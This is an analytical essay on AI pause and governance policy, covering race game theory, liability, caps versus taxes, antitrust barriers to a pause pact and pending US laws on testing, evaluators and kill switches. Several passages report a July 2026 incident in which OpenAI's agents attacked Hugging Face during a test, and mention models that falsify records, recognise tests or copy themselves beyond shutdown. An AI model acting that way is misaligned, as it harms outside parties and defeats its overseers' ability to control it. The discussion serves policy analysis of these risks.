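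Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because a leader can spend its lead on safety without a new regulator, and the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a similar idea in 2024 to argue for racing, so that the United States could build a healthy lead and later spend part of it on getting safety right. Rendall and colleagues answer that China might attack before it fell hopelessly behind, and that the present American government has shown little interest in spending a lead on alignment. There is also little lead to spend after more than two years of fierce competition.

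China may not be racing at all. Rendall and colleagues see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they cite research finding that the claim that China is rushing to build superintelligence comes almost entirely from people connected with the United States, many of them in the technology industry. They also note that Washington has let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China, which would be odd if the two countries were racing. In 2025, however, the head of Alibaba announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Openness also suits a country that is behind and wants customers, so China's lack of secrecy is weak evidence of what it would do if it saw a chance to lead.

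### The race as a game

Whether two countries race depends on what each expects to gain and lose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the usual picture, a prisoner's dilemma. If neither country races, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Both countries race because each does better by racing, whatever the other does.

They then lower two of the payoffs. If both countries race, each gets only 1 point because catastrophe is more likely, and racing alone is worth 3 because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it still never does worse than holding back. If its rival holds back, a country gets 3 either way, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. To change the outcome, racing alone has to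 be worth less than holding back together.

Not building AI can be in a country's interest if losing control of it is likely enough or bad enough. In Grace's model of two countries deciding whether to build AI, building lowers a country's payoff by 1 unit, a country that builds alone takes 10 from the other, and each loses 10 in a catastrophe. With these payoffs, a country should always build if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%. Between 45% and 90% it should do whatever its rival does, and above 90% it should never build.

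A catastrophe in that game costs a country no more than defeat does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let it cost more, and then a much smaller risk is enough. In their model a country's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

Here, s is the chance that a country keeps control of its superintelligence if it wins, and s′ is the same chance for its rival. A country that pauses has an s of 1, and one that races has an s of 0.85, which means a 15% risk of losing control if it wins. C is the harm from losing control, which both countries suffer whichever one causes it. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything).

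The table shows country A's expected payoff under this formula when it faces an evenly matched rival, country B. If one country races while the other pauses, the one that races wins 82% of the time. The winner takes everything, so a safe win is worth 100 points and a safe loss is worth 0.

| What the countries do | Losing control costs 100 | Losing control costs 400 | Losing control costs 1,000 |
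|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A races, B pauses | 57 | 20 | −53 |
| A pauses, B races | 6 | −31 | −104 |
| Both race | 28 | −18 | −108 |

When the harm from losing control is set at 100, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 400, country A does best by copying country B, so a moratorium is stable if each country trusts the other to keep it, and a race is stable if they don't. At 1,000, A should pause even if B races. The thresholds between these three cases are about 160 and 890.

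So a moratorium can serve both countries' interests if the gap in value between defeat and losing control is more than about 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat. Anyone who thinks a country can recover from defeat but not from extinction should readily accept that. But leaders don't always think this way. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which ranks defeat below death. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. Two of these researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, and the polls they cite are mainly American. The game depends on how the leaders of the United States and China see the risk, and President Trump has publicly dismissed it.

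The model also favors a moratorium by assuming that pausing removes the risk completely. If pausing lowered the risk only from 15% to 10%, and racing gave the same advantage as before, the cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable would rise from about 160 to about 600. The prospects for a diplomatic agreement to pause therefore depend partly on how much the extra time helps with alignment.

A large lead makes it easier for the leader to slow down, but it can make the follower less willing to join in. Suppose country A is far enough ahead of country B to win 88% of the time when both behave alike. If the harm from losing control is between about 140 and 360, A prefers to pause whatever B does, but B prefers to race because A's pause is its one chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion".

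These payoffs leave out war, which could result from a race or from an attempt to stop one. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength, and a country that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Some strategists want to use this fear as a deterrent, with each country threatening to sabotage any rival that gets close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might slow AI for a while, but they warn that if sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a country might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed it contained a forbidden system.

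### Technologies that people have held back

Grace lists technologies that people have held back, in response to the common view that debating a slowdown is pointless because nobody can hold back a technology as useful as AI. The list includes human cloning, geoengineering, strep A vaccines, nuclear power, fracking, gene drives (which spread a chosen gene through a wild population), recreational drugs and the genetic modification of humans. In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different species stopped some of their own experiments until they had agreed on safety rules.

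She also argues that economic pressure is weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, when bacterial illnesses were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. Countries can also hold back without a treaty. Hardly any try to genetically modify babies, though it might make them more competitive, and China imprisoned a scientist who did it.

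These examples refute the claim that slowing a valuable technology is impossible or unheard of, which is all Grace needs them to do, but they may not predict what would happen with AI. A genetically modified baby takes decades to grow up, while a better AI model can earn billions of dollars within months. The biologists who halted their experiments were a small group of academics who weren't competing with a trillion-dollar company. Governments banned CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, when industry depended on them, but industry could switch to other chemicals. Superintelligence has no obvious substitute, although narrower AI tools could provide some of the same benefits.

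Nuclear weapons are closer to AI in their military value. Governments have kept most countries from acquiring them, but the great powers had built huge arsenals first. That precedent suggests it is much easier to stop others from getting a powerful technology than to give it up oneself.

AI is easier to restrain in two respects. Training a frontier model takes vast numbers of advanced chips that only a few companies can make, and a misaligned superintelligence would threaten its own builders. Grace compares the second point to eating sand, which people everywhere avoid without any agreement because they know it is bad for them. But the danger deters builders only to the extent that they believe in it, and many of them believe in it and are building anyway.

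### The power to enforce a pause

If people don't slow down voluntarily, someone has to force them to. Belrose guessed in 2023 that a successful global pause would have a 30–40% chance of leading to tyranny, and put the risk from misaligned AI at only 1–2%. On those numbers, a pause is a very bad idea. If tyranny is as bad as extinction and a pause would halve the risk from AI, the pause would be worthwhile only if that risk were above 60–80%. If the chance of tyranny were 3%, the risk from AI would only have to exceed 6%.

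The argument therefore depends on the first number, which has little evidence behind it. Belrose thought a pause would probably need some form of global government. A critic replied that the danger depends on how a pause is enforced, since a treaty with inspectors is very different from a world body with its own army, and that decades of controls on nuclear weapons have not produced a world dictatorship. AI could also help dictators if nobody paused, so only the danger that a pause adds counts against it. Still, Belrose's worry gets stronger with time. While dangerous training needs enormous data centres, inspectors can ignore smaller computers. As algorithms improve, they would have to watch ever smaller ones, and a pause of several decades might need the surveillance that its critics fear.

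A pause might also never end. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, because whenever the launch day comes, waiting a little longer seems sensible. The delay could continue even if everyone's preferences were consistent over time. The people who decide will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they can wait, and by the time they can't, younger people will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but a tightly enforced worldwide ban would remove the competition. On the person-affecting view, permanent delay would mean that everyone now alive dies at about the usual age. On the impersonal view, it could forfeit much of the future that the pause was supposed to protect.

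### Pausing too early

If governments pause AI development and nothing seems to come of it, the public may also refuse a later pause that would be more useful. Unheeded warnings carry a similar risk, because each year without a catastrophe makes the people who gave them look foolish. Bostrom adds that a campaign for a pause could lead AI companies to unite against outside pressure and sideline their safety researchers, or produce rules that add paperwork without reducing the danger.

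In the earlier example of a late pause, launching AGI carried a 50% risk. A year of early delay removed a twentieth of that risk, and a year's pause once AGI existed removed half. If the late pause would otherwise have a 50% chance of happening, the early delay is worthwhile only if it lowers that chance by less than about eight percentage points.

There is little sign so far that premature calls have this effect. The 2023 letter called for a six-month pause that never happened, and critics mocked its signatories when no disaster followed. But three years later the heads of the leading companies were calling for a slower pace themselves. Bostrom accepts that even a failed campaign can help, for instance by making funding for safety research look like a moderate compromise. But an actual pause that raised prices, cut jobs and delayed medicines might cause much more resentment than an unsuccessful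 appeal, which does the public no harm.

### Failing later, from higher up

A stranger objection is that safety research itself could make an AI failure more harmful. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk would only help her climb high enough for the fall to kill her. They argue that AI safety work may be like the chalk. If a serious failure is bound to happen eventually, better safety measures postpone it until AI is more powerful and the failure does more harm.

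They don't necessarily want anyone to accept this conclusion, but they think it is hard to avoid. They answer the objection that safety might improve faster than the danger grows by arguing that every safety measure depends on fallible people at some point, and that near-perfect safety is far harder to achieve than destruction. Even if AI helped safety and destruction equally, the danger would sometimes be ahead, and one such moment could be enough for destruction to occur.

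If the argument worked, it would undermine the main purpose of a slowdown, which is to know more about safety by the time AI reaches each new level of capability. Its weak point is using the first failure as the measure of harm. A climber who falls from four feet can get up, start again and later fall from higher. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company still released GPT-6 Astra in September. An early failure prevents a worse one only if people respond by stopping or by learning to develop AI safely. Learning to do that requires the research that Cappelen and his co-authors call into question.

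The argument is stronger against safety measures that hide a problem without fixing it. If OpenAI had run its July tests with the safeguards it uses for the public, the attack might never have happened, and far fewer people would know that its models would attempt one. Training that only makes a model's misbehavior harder to see would be worse, because the first failure anyone noticed might come from a system too powerful to stop.

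## What kind of rule suits an extinction risk

Many opponents of new AI rules would rely on liability, which works fairly well for ordinary accidents, badly for very large ones, and not at all for extinction. Under liability, a company that sells a faulty heater may have to compensate the people it burns, which gives it a reason to make safer heaters even if no official understands heaters.

### When nobody can pay or sue

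*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives four considerations for deciding whether liability or safety regulation would control a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. AI companies know far more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. But no company could pay for a global catastrophe, and the victims might be unable to sue.

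A company can lose no more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who treats a possible $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could cause a $50 trillion disaster, and a $5 billion safety measure would cut the chance from 1% to 0.9%. The measure would reduce the world's expected loss by $50 billion but the company's by only $1 billion, so the company would save money by skipping it.

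This example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless. If courts treated the $5 billion measure as part of proper care, adopting it would free the company from the whole 1% chance of losing $1 trillion. The company would adopt the measure because that chance amounts to an expected loss of $10 billion. Negligence therefore works better than strict liability when a company can't pay in full. But a court would have to know what proper care is, and nobody yet knows what it takes to align a superintelligence.

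Governments could also require insurance. Shavell finds that this works if insurers can see how careful a company is and charge it accordingly. If they can't, a fully insured company has no financial reason to be careful, and the requirement makes things worse.

After an extinction, there would be no victims left to bring a claim, no courts to hear it and no insurers to pay it. An AI company's owners would lose their shares and their lives with or without a liability law, so the law would give them no extra reason for caution.

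### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to apply liability before a catastrophe happens. He accepts that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He would therefore let courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when an AI does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done much worse.

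Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that ordinary damages would cover only the small harm a misaligned system caused, even though its developer had also risked a much larger one. A system that reveals itself while its developers can still shut it down could have waited until they couldn't, and done far more harm.

To make a company bear the full expected cost of a catastrophe, the damages for a near miss would have to be

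(chance of catastrophe × harm from catastrophe) / chance of a near miss

At the $10 million per life that American agencies use, the death of 8.3 billion people is a harm of $83 quadrillion. If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it and a one-in-ten chance of a near miss, the right damages for a near miss are $830 billion, which a trillion-dollar company could just about pay. If the chance of extinction is one in 10,000, the damages are $83 trillion, which would bankrupt the company. So full damages are only practical for risks far smaller than those most people in this debate fear.

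The threat of bankruptcy is still a powerful incentive, but it partly encourages companies to prevent near misses without doing much about the underlying risk of catastrophe. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that this might happen. He would set higher damages for failures whose prevention would do more to reduce that risk. This is sensible in principle, but a court would need to understand AI very well to apply it.

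The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how hard it would be to calculate damages. Amodei acknowledges that the economic damage was minimal, so ordinary compensation would barely affect OpenAI. To set punitive damages, a court would have to estimate how likely similar agents were to cause a catastrophe. Estimates of the chance of extinction from AI differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and the damages would differ just as much.

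In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) acknowledges other gaps. Some catastrophes may happen without an earlier near miss. Developers could move to countries with weaker laws, where damages may be hard to collect. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and their officials respond more to politics than to money, so liability would do little if a state took over the leading laboratories. Liability also can't hold a company responsible for making its rivals hurry.

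Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the view of three other scholars that liability should mainly fill gaps until regulators write proper rules. His current proposal, described in a notice for a talk he gave at Harvard (2026), combines strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. This would probably make companies more careful about many harms short of extinction, but preventing extinction has to depend mainly on something other than liability. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and companies may escape paying.

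### Caps and taxes

The government collects a tax before the harm, so a tax doesn't depend on anyone surviving to sue. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman asked when a tax on a harmful activity is better than a cap, and *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2018) restates the answer. If officials knew exactly what it costs companies to cut back, a tax and a cap could achieve the same result. When they don't, a tax fixes the price of the activity but leaves its amount uncertain, while a cap fixes the amount but leaves the cost uncertain.

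Suppose each tonne of a factory's waste does $100 of damage to a lake. With a tax of $100 a tonne, the factory will prevent every tonne that costs less than $100 to prevent and pay the tax on the rest. This is the right outcome, even if officials don't know the factory's costs. A cap might force it to spend $300 to prevent $100 of damage.

Now suppose the waste is harmless up to 100 tonnes, but any more kills all the fish. Officials set a tax that they expect to hold the factory to 90 tonnes. If cutting waste costs more than they expected, the factory will pay the tax, release 120 tonnes and kill the fish. A cap of 90 tonnes would save the fish however much the cuts cost the factory.

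In Weitzman's simplest model, the advantage of a tax over a cap is

σ²(c − b) / (2c²)

Here b is how steeply the harm from each extra unit rises, c is how steeply the cost of preventing each extra unit rises, and σ² measures how uncertain officials are about that cost. The tax is better when c is larger than b, and the cap is better when b is larger. Near a cliff, where a small increase causes a sudden jump in harm, b is very large, which favors the cap.

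AI may have such a cliff, since a system just too weak to defeat humanity might do limited damage and a slightly stronger one might kill everyone. But nobody knows where the cliff is, which weakens the case for a cap. In *Climate Change Catastrophes*, Pizer (2003) studied the same problem for global warming. When he assumed that damage rises gently with temperature, the best tax was worth about $350 billion and the best cap only $70 billion. He then assumed much steeper damage, in some cases a loss of 1.3% of world output at three degrees of warming and 45% at six. Caps now did better, but the best cap never beat the best tax by more than 10%.

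One reason is that a cap on emissions does not directly control the temperature, because scientists are unsure how much warming a given amount of emissions will cause. Uncertainty about the cliff's position also matters, because it spreads the expected damage over a wide range of temperatures and makes the total seem to rise gradually. Pizer left this second uncertainty out of his simulations, and including it would have weakened the case for caps further.

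The same problems arise with a cap on the computing power used to train AI. Suppose the dangerous amount is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10 and 20 times the amount used in today's largest training run. Within that range, each increase equal to today's largest run adds ten percentage points to the chance of disaster, so the expected harm rises steadily. In theory a tax would work as well as a cap. The right tax on each increase would be a tenth of the value of everyone's lives, which no company could pay, so it would amount to a cap at 10 times today's largest run. A legislature would be more likely to choose a tax that companies could afford, and the company most confident of winning the race would then pay it and carry on.

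A cap suits AI better than a tax, mainly because no government is likely to set the tax high enough and officials can only guess what a company would pay to reach superintelligence first. The main lesson of Pizer's model still applies, which is that avoiding the catastrophe matters much more than avoiding it in the most efficient way.

Governments don't have to choose between a tax and a cap. Weisbach, also writing about climate policy, notes that Weitzman's comparison assumes a flat tax and a fixed cap that nobody can revise. A tax that rose steeply as models approached a suspected danger level would work much like a cap. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a modest tax would give regulators a steady income, which could help them enforce a cap. The choice of what to tax also matters. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) favours taxing the output that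 AI companies sell. That may be a good way to replace lost income tax, but it would miss a powerful model that a company kept for its own research.

### Precaution and its limits

Someone still has to decide how strict the cap should be, with very poor evidence about the danger. One answer is the precautionary principle, which in its strong form requires regulators to act against a possible danger even when they are unsure it is real. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that every option usually carries possible dangers. Banning a new drug protects some patients from side effects but may kill others who needed it, so under the strong principle regulators could neither ban the drug nor allow it.

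Sunstein kept a narrower version of the precautionary principle for catastrophes. If regulators can't attach a reliable probability to a disaster, they may reasonably guard against the worst case, as long as this doesn't cost too much or create a similar danger elsewhere. This fits AI well enough to support safety tests and inspections, but it gives much less support to a long halt, which would be very costly and might create dangers of its own.

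Critics object that if the possible loss is large enough, a tiny probability of it could justify anything. If humanity's future is worth a billion good years, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion is worth a year's delay. By that reasoning, a government could ban almost anything for a year. Somebody can always imagine a one-in-a-billion chance that a new video game will inspire the person who destroys the world, though it is just as easy to imagine that the game will inspire the person who saves it.

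One response is to set a probability floor and ignore risks below it. The floor has to apply to an industry's total risk rather than to each model. If regulators ignored every risk below one in 10,000, companies could train a thousand models with a one-in-20,000 risk each, and the chance of at least one disaster would be about 5%. Nobody can measure such small risks directly, so the floor would have to be a standard of evidence. Regulators might ask for a plausible account of how the disaster would happen and for signs that some of the steps are already possible. The July incident meets that standard for agents that organise themselves against their developers' wishes, but not for a complete takeover.

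A regulator should also count the risks that its rule creates. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cap lowers the risk of extinction from the companies it binds by 0.1 percentage points. If the cap also adds 0.04 points by moving some work to less careful developers and 0.03 points by making war more likely, the net reduction is 0.03 points. The deaths that a delay would cause belong in the same comparison. Counting all these harms would rule out many policies that look attractive when people consider only the danger from AI.

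An expiry clause limits the harm from a cap that proves unnecessary. People can end such a delay, though they could not undo extinction. Suppose a legislature is considering a 20-year cap but thinks there is only a 20% chance that later evidence will show it is needed. If the cap expires after two years unless the evidence supports keeping it for the full 20, its expected length falls from 20 years to 5.6.

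Automatic expiry is also risky, because a divided legislature might let a necessary rule lapse. A review clause keeps the rule in force until somebody repeals it, but makes an unnecessary rule more likely to last for decades. A reasonable compromise might be automatic expiry for the most burdensome limits and regular review for lighter duties such as reporting. Raising an expiring cap in steps would limit the overhang.

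So a government can take a small chance of extinction seriously without banning everything that might conceivably cause it. How much weight future people deserve and how high the floor should be are still open questions.

### Why companies might not slow down by themselves

Even a company whose leaders fear extinction has a weak reason to slow down alone. If a slowdown cost it $50 billion and lowered everyone's risk of dying by one in 10,000, the slowdown would save 830,000 lives on average. A company with 5,000 employees would bear the whole cost, but its employees would account for only half a life of that total. The benefit would also shrink if its rivals kept going.

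David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, thinks companies should deal with the risk themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks replied to Amodei and Altman in September that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could agree among themselves not to develop it. He told them to stop asking for an antitrust exemption, which he said would let them form a cartel, and for an approval system that would replace product liability. He thinks liability and market pressure already discipline them. He told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

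Sacks is right that a company can act alone. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra without a law requiring it, and Axios reports that the July incident forced the company to pause its model training. He also has reason to be suspicious of an exemption, since companies could use safety talks to limit competition. But liability has the weaknesses described above, and an agreement between companies not to build something may be illegal.

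Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that American courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for them. A company can pause on its own with little legal risk, but doing so doesn't achieve much. A pause works better if companies commit to it, check on each other and punish anyone who breaks it, but these features also help to prove an illegal agreement. Safety may not be a defence, since the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Companies that lost in court could owe three times the damage they caused.

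The antitrust risk is no longer hypothetical, because four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google within days of the exchange between Amodei and Sacks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they rely on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust exemption and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) mentions a claim that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers. The suit may fail, but it will make company lawyers more cautious.

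Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires companies to stop when their models reach specified levels of capability. A company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its competitors, so it needs no antitrust exemption. The law would also address Sacks's worry about a cartel better than an exemption would, because the government would set the limit. And it would bind unwilling companies. Hoffman (2026) notes in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* that Mark Zuckerberg does not want to take part in a joint slowdown.

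For some companies, the main value of a law may be that they can trust their rivals to obey it. Felstead quotes Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Penalties matter more for companies that would keep racing even if everyone else stopped.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry set the pace at all. He believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which is winning the race and has not put off its plans to go public. He is particularly doubtful about evaluators who work inside a company with its permission, unlike bank supervisors, whom banks accept because the government requires them. He expects an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the staff at the next desk to eventually apply for a job there, and he expects the result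 to resemble Arthur Andersen's failure to check Enron.

Karpf is probably right about voluntary monitoring, but he overstates how much Amodei wants self-regulation. Amodei has asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, and he says some forms of coordination need government support. Requiring monitoring by law doesn't guarantee independence either, because officials can hope for jobs in the industry too and will depend on companies for much of what they know. But under a legal requirement, a company at least couldn't send the evaluators away when their findings become inconvenient.

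### A checklist

A rule against extinction risk should meet five conditions:

- It acts before the harm. Compensation, fines and new laws after a catastrophe are useless if nobody survives it.
- It covers training and internal use as well as release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that applied only to products on sale would have missed them.
- It binds everyone able to build such systems, including armed forces and developers who give their models away. Binding developers abroad would take an international agreement.
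- It has a measurable trigger. European law and a former American executive order both used training compute, which officials can check before a model exists. Because better methods let companies do more with the same compute, the rule also needs tests of what models can do and a way to update the threshold.
- It can be lifted. The rule should state what evidence would end the restriction and who would judge it, and a developer should have a realistic way to produce that evidence.

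## National measures from safety tests to speed limits

National rules for frontier AI could be as mild as making companies publish their safety plans, or as strict as forbidding them to build superintelligence. The laws in force are near the mild end, but American proposals became much stricter during 2026. On 30 November Amodei outlined a law of his own in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describe its five parts:

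- Companies assess a frontier model's risks whenever they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, test every frontier model, and the government can block its training, internal use or release.
- Embedded evaluators work inside every frontier company.
- A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
- Companies may not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

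The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### Publishing plans and reporting incidents

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report incidents. Both laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare.

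The European Union's AI Act covers more developers and requires more of them. It presumes that any general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must try to make it misbehave, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and order them to withdraw a model from the European market.

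Disclosure reduces extinction risk only indirectly. If officials learn that models have begun to attack outside systems or falsify records, they can respond before stronger models arrive. Disclosure delays development by little more than the time it takes to write the reports, so people who think extinction is very unlikely can still support it. Fist and Khan include transparency about automated AI research among seven steps they would take even if the risk turns out to be low. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill in Congress, is similarly modest. According to the Office of Congressman Whitesides, it would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, to track how well AI can develop more AI by itself.

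If the risk is high, however, disclosure is far too weak. Under SB 53, a company could report that its next model had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone and then legally train it, as long as its own published plan allowed this. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaigning groups argued that transparency will fall short without binding standards. They said it should now be clear that advanced AI poses "plausibly existential risks".

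### Compulsory tests and audits

A compulsory test might stop a company from relying on its own judgement of a model's safety. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The last two bear most directly on extinction.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, relies on audits instead. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that a developer's duties would grow with its size. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish basic information about it and report incidents. Companies that had also spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would also have to publish a safety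 plan and undergo a yearly independent audit. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. The revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards, so auditors would probably have to judge a company mostly by its own plan.

How well audits work depends largely on who chooses the auditors and what they have to check. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have required evaluators to register with the Commerce Department but not to hold a licence, and it would have let AI companies pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei's November outline requires a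 licence for third-party testers, which is a clear improvement.

Safety tests need not cause much delay. The US government already gets 30 days of early access to new models under a voluntary programme, and testing for that long would delay each release by about a month at most. But an unsafe model can pass a test if it recognises that it is being tested, which is a reason to give evaluators access to more than the finished model.

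### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator can examine models that a company never releases, follow an experiment as it runs and talk to worried staff. Before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an evaluator might have questioned OpenAI's decision to test its models' hacking skills with fewer safeguards than usual. Evaluators alone slow development very little, but stricter rules depend on someone being able to check what a company's computers are doing.

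Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps across the industry. The Accord is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?*, so the Accord is not specifically about superintelligence as most researchers use the word.)

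According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company that broke these promises would be embarrassed but would probably face no legal penalty.

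Senator Adam Schiff of California wants to require independent monitors. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) writes that he has been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind for years" and that Congress cannot leave AI companies to regulate themselves.

Embedded evaluators would also learn trade secrets, and any who left for a rival would take that knowledge with them. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that AIs could do some of the auditing, because an AI's memory can be wiped afterward. This would protect the secrets only if the auditing AI were trustworthy.

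### Licences and the power to block a model

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, give the government power to block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The bills differ in who would do the testing and how far the government's powers would extend.

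| Bill | Who tests models | What a company needs | Limits on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No approval and no federal safety standard | No |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Approval before release | No |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Compliance with federal safety standards | Yes |

A licensing system such as the MONITOR Act's puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is appropriate when the harm would be irreversible. But a licence required only for release doesn't prevent an AI from escaping before its developer applies. The SAFE draft, by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would require tests before internal use as well. Amodei would go further and let the government block training, through a defined procedure meant to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions.

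The wording of a blocking power matters as much as its existence. Anthropic's leaked draft would have allowed the government to block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and involved either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could have suspended a model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

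Requiring an imminent danger is reasonable when a mistake would cost a company billions of dollars and the harm would be limited. It makes much less sense for a misaligned system that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped, because the danger might not be provable until it was too late. After days of criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of its draft that overrode state laws. In November, Amodei argued that federal law should mainly set minimum standards and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

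Blocking a model also requires a way to turn it off. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. This would place little burden on developers and would help against an obvious malfunction, but it would not help much against a system that had copied itself to computers its developer didn't control.

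The SAFE draft's greatest weakness is its slow start. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would begin only 18 months after the bill became law. If METR's trend continued, the time horizon of the best public models would double five times in those 18 months, from 27 hours to more than 800.

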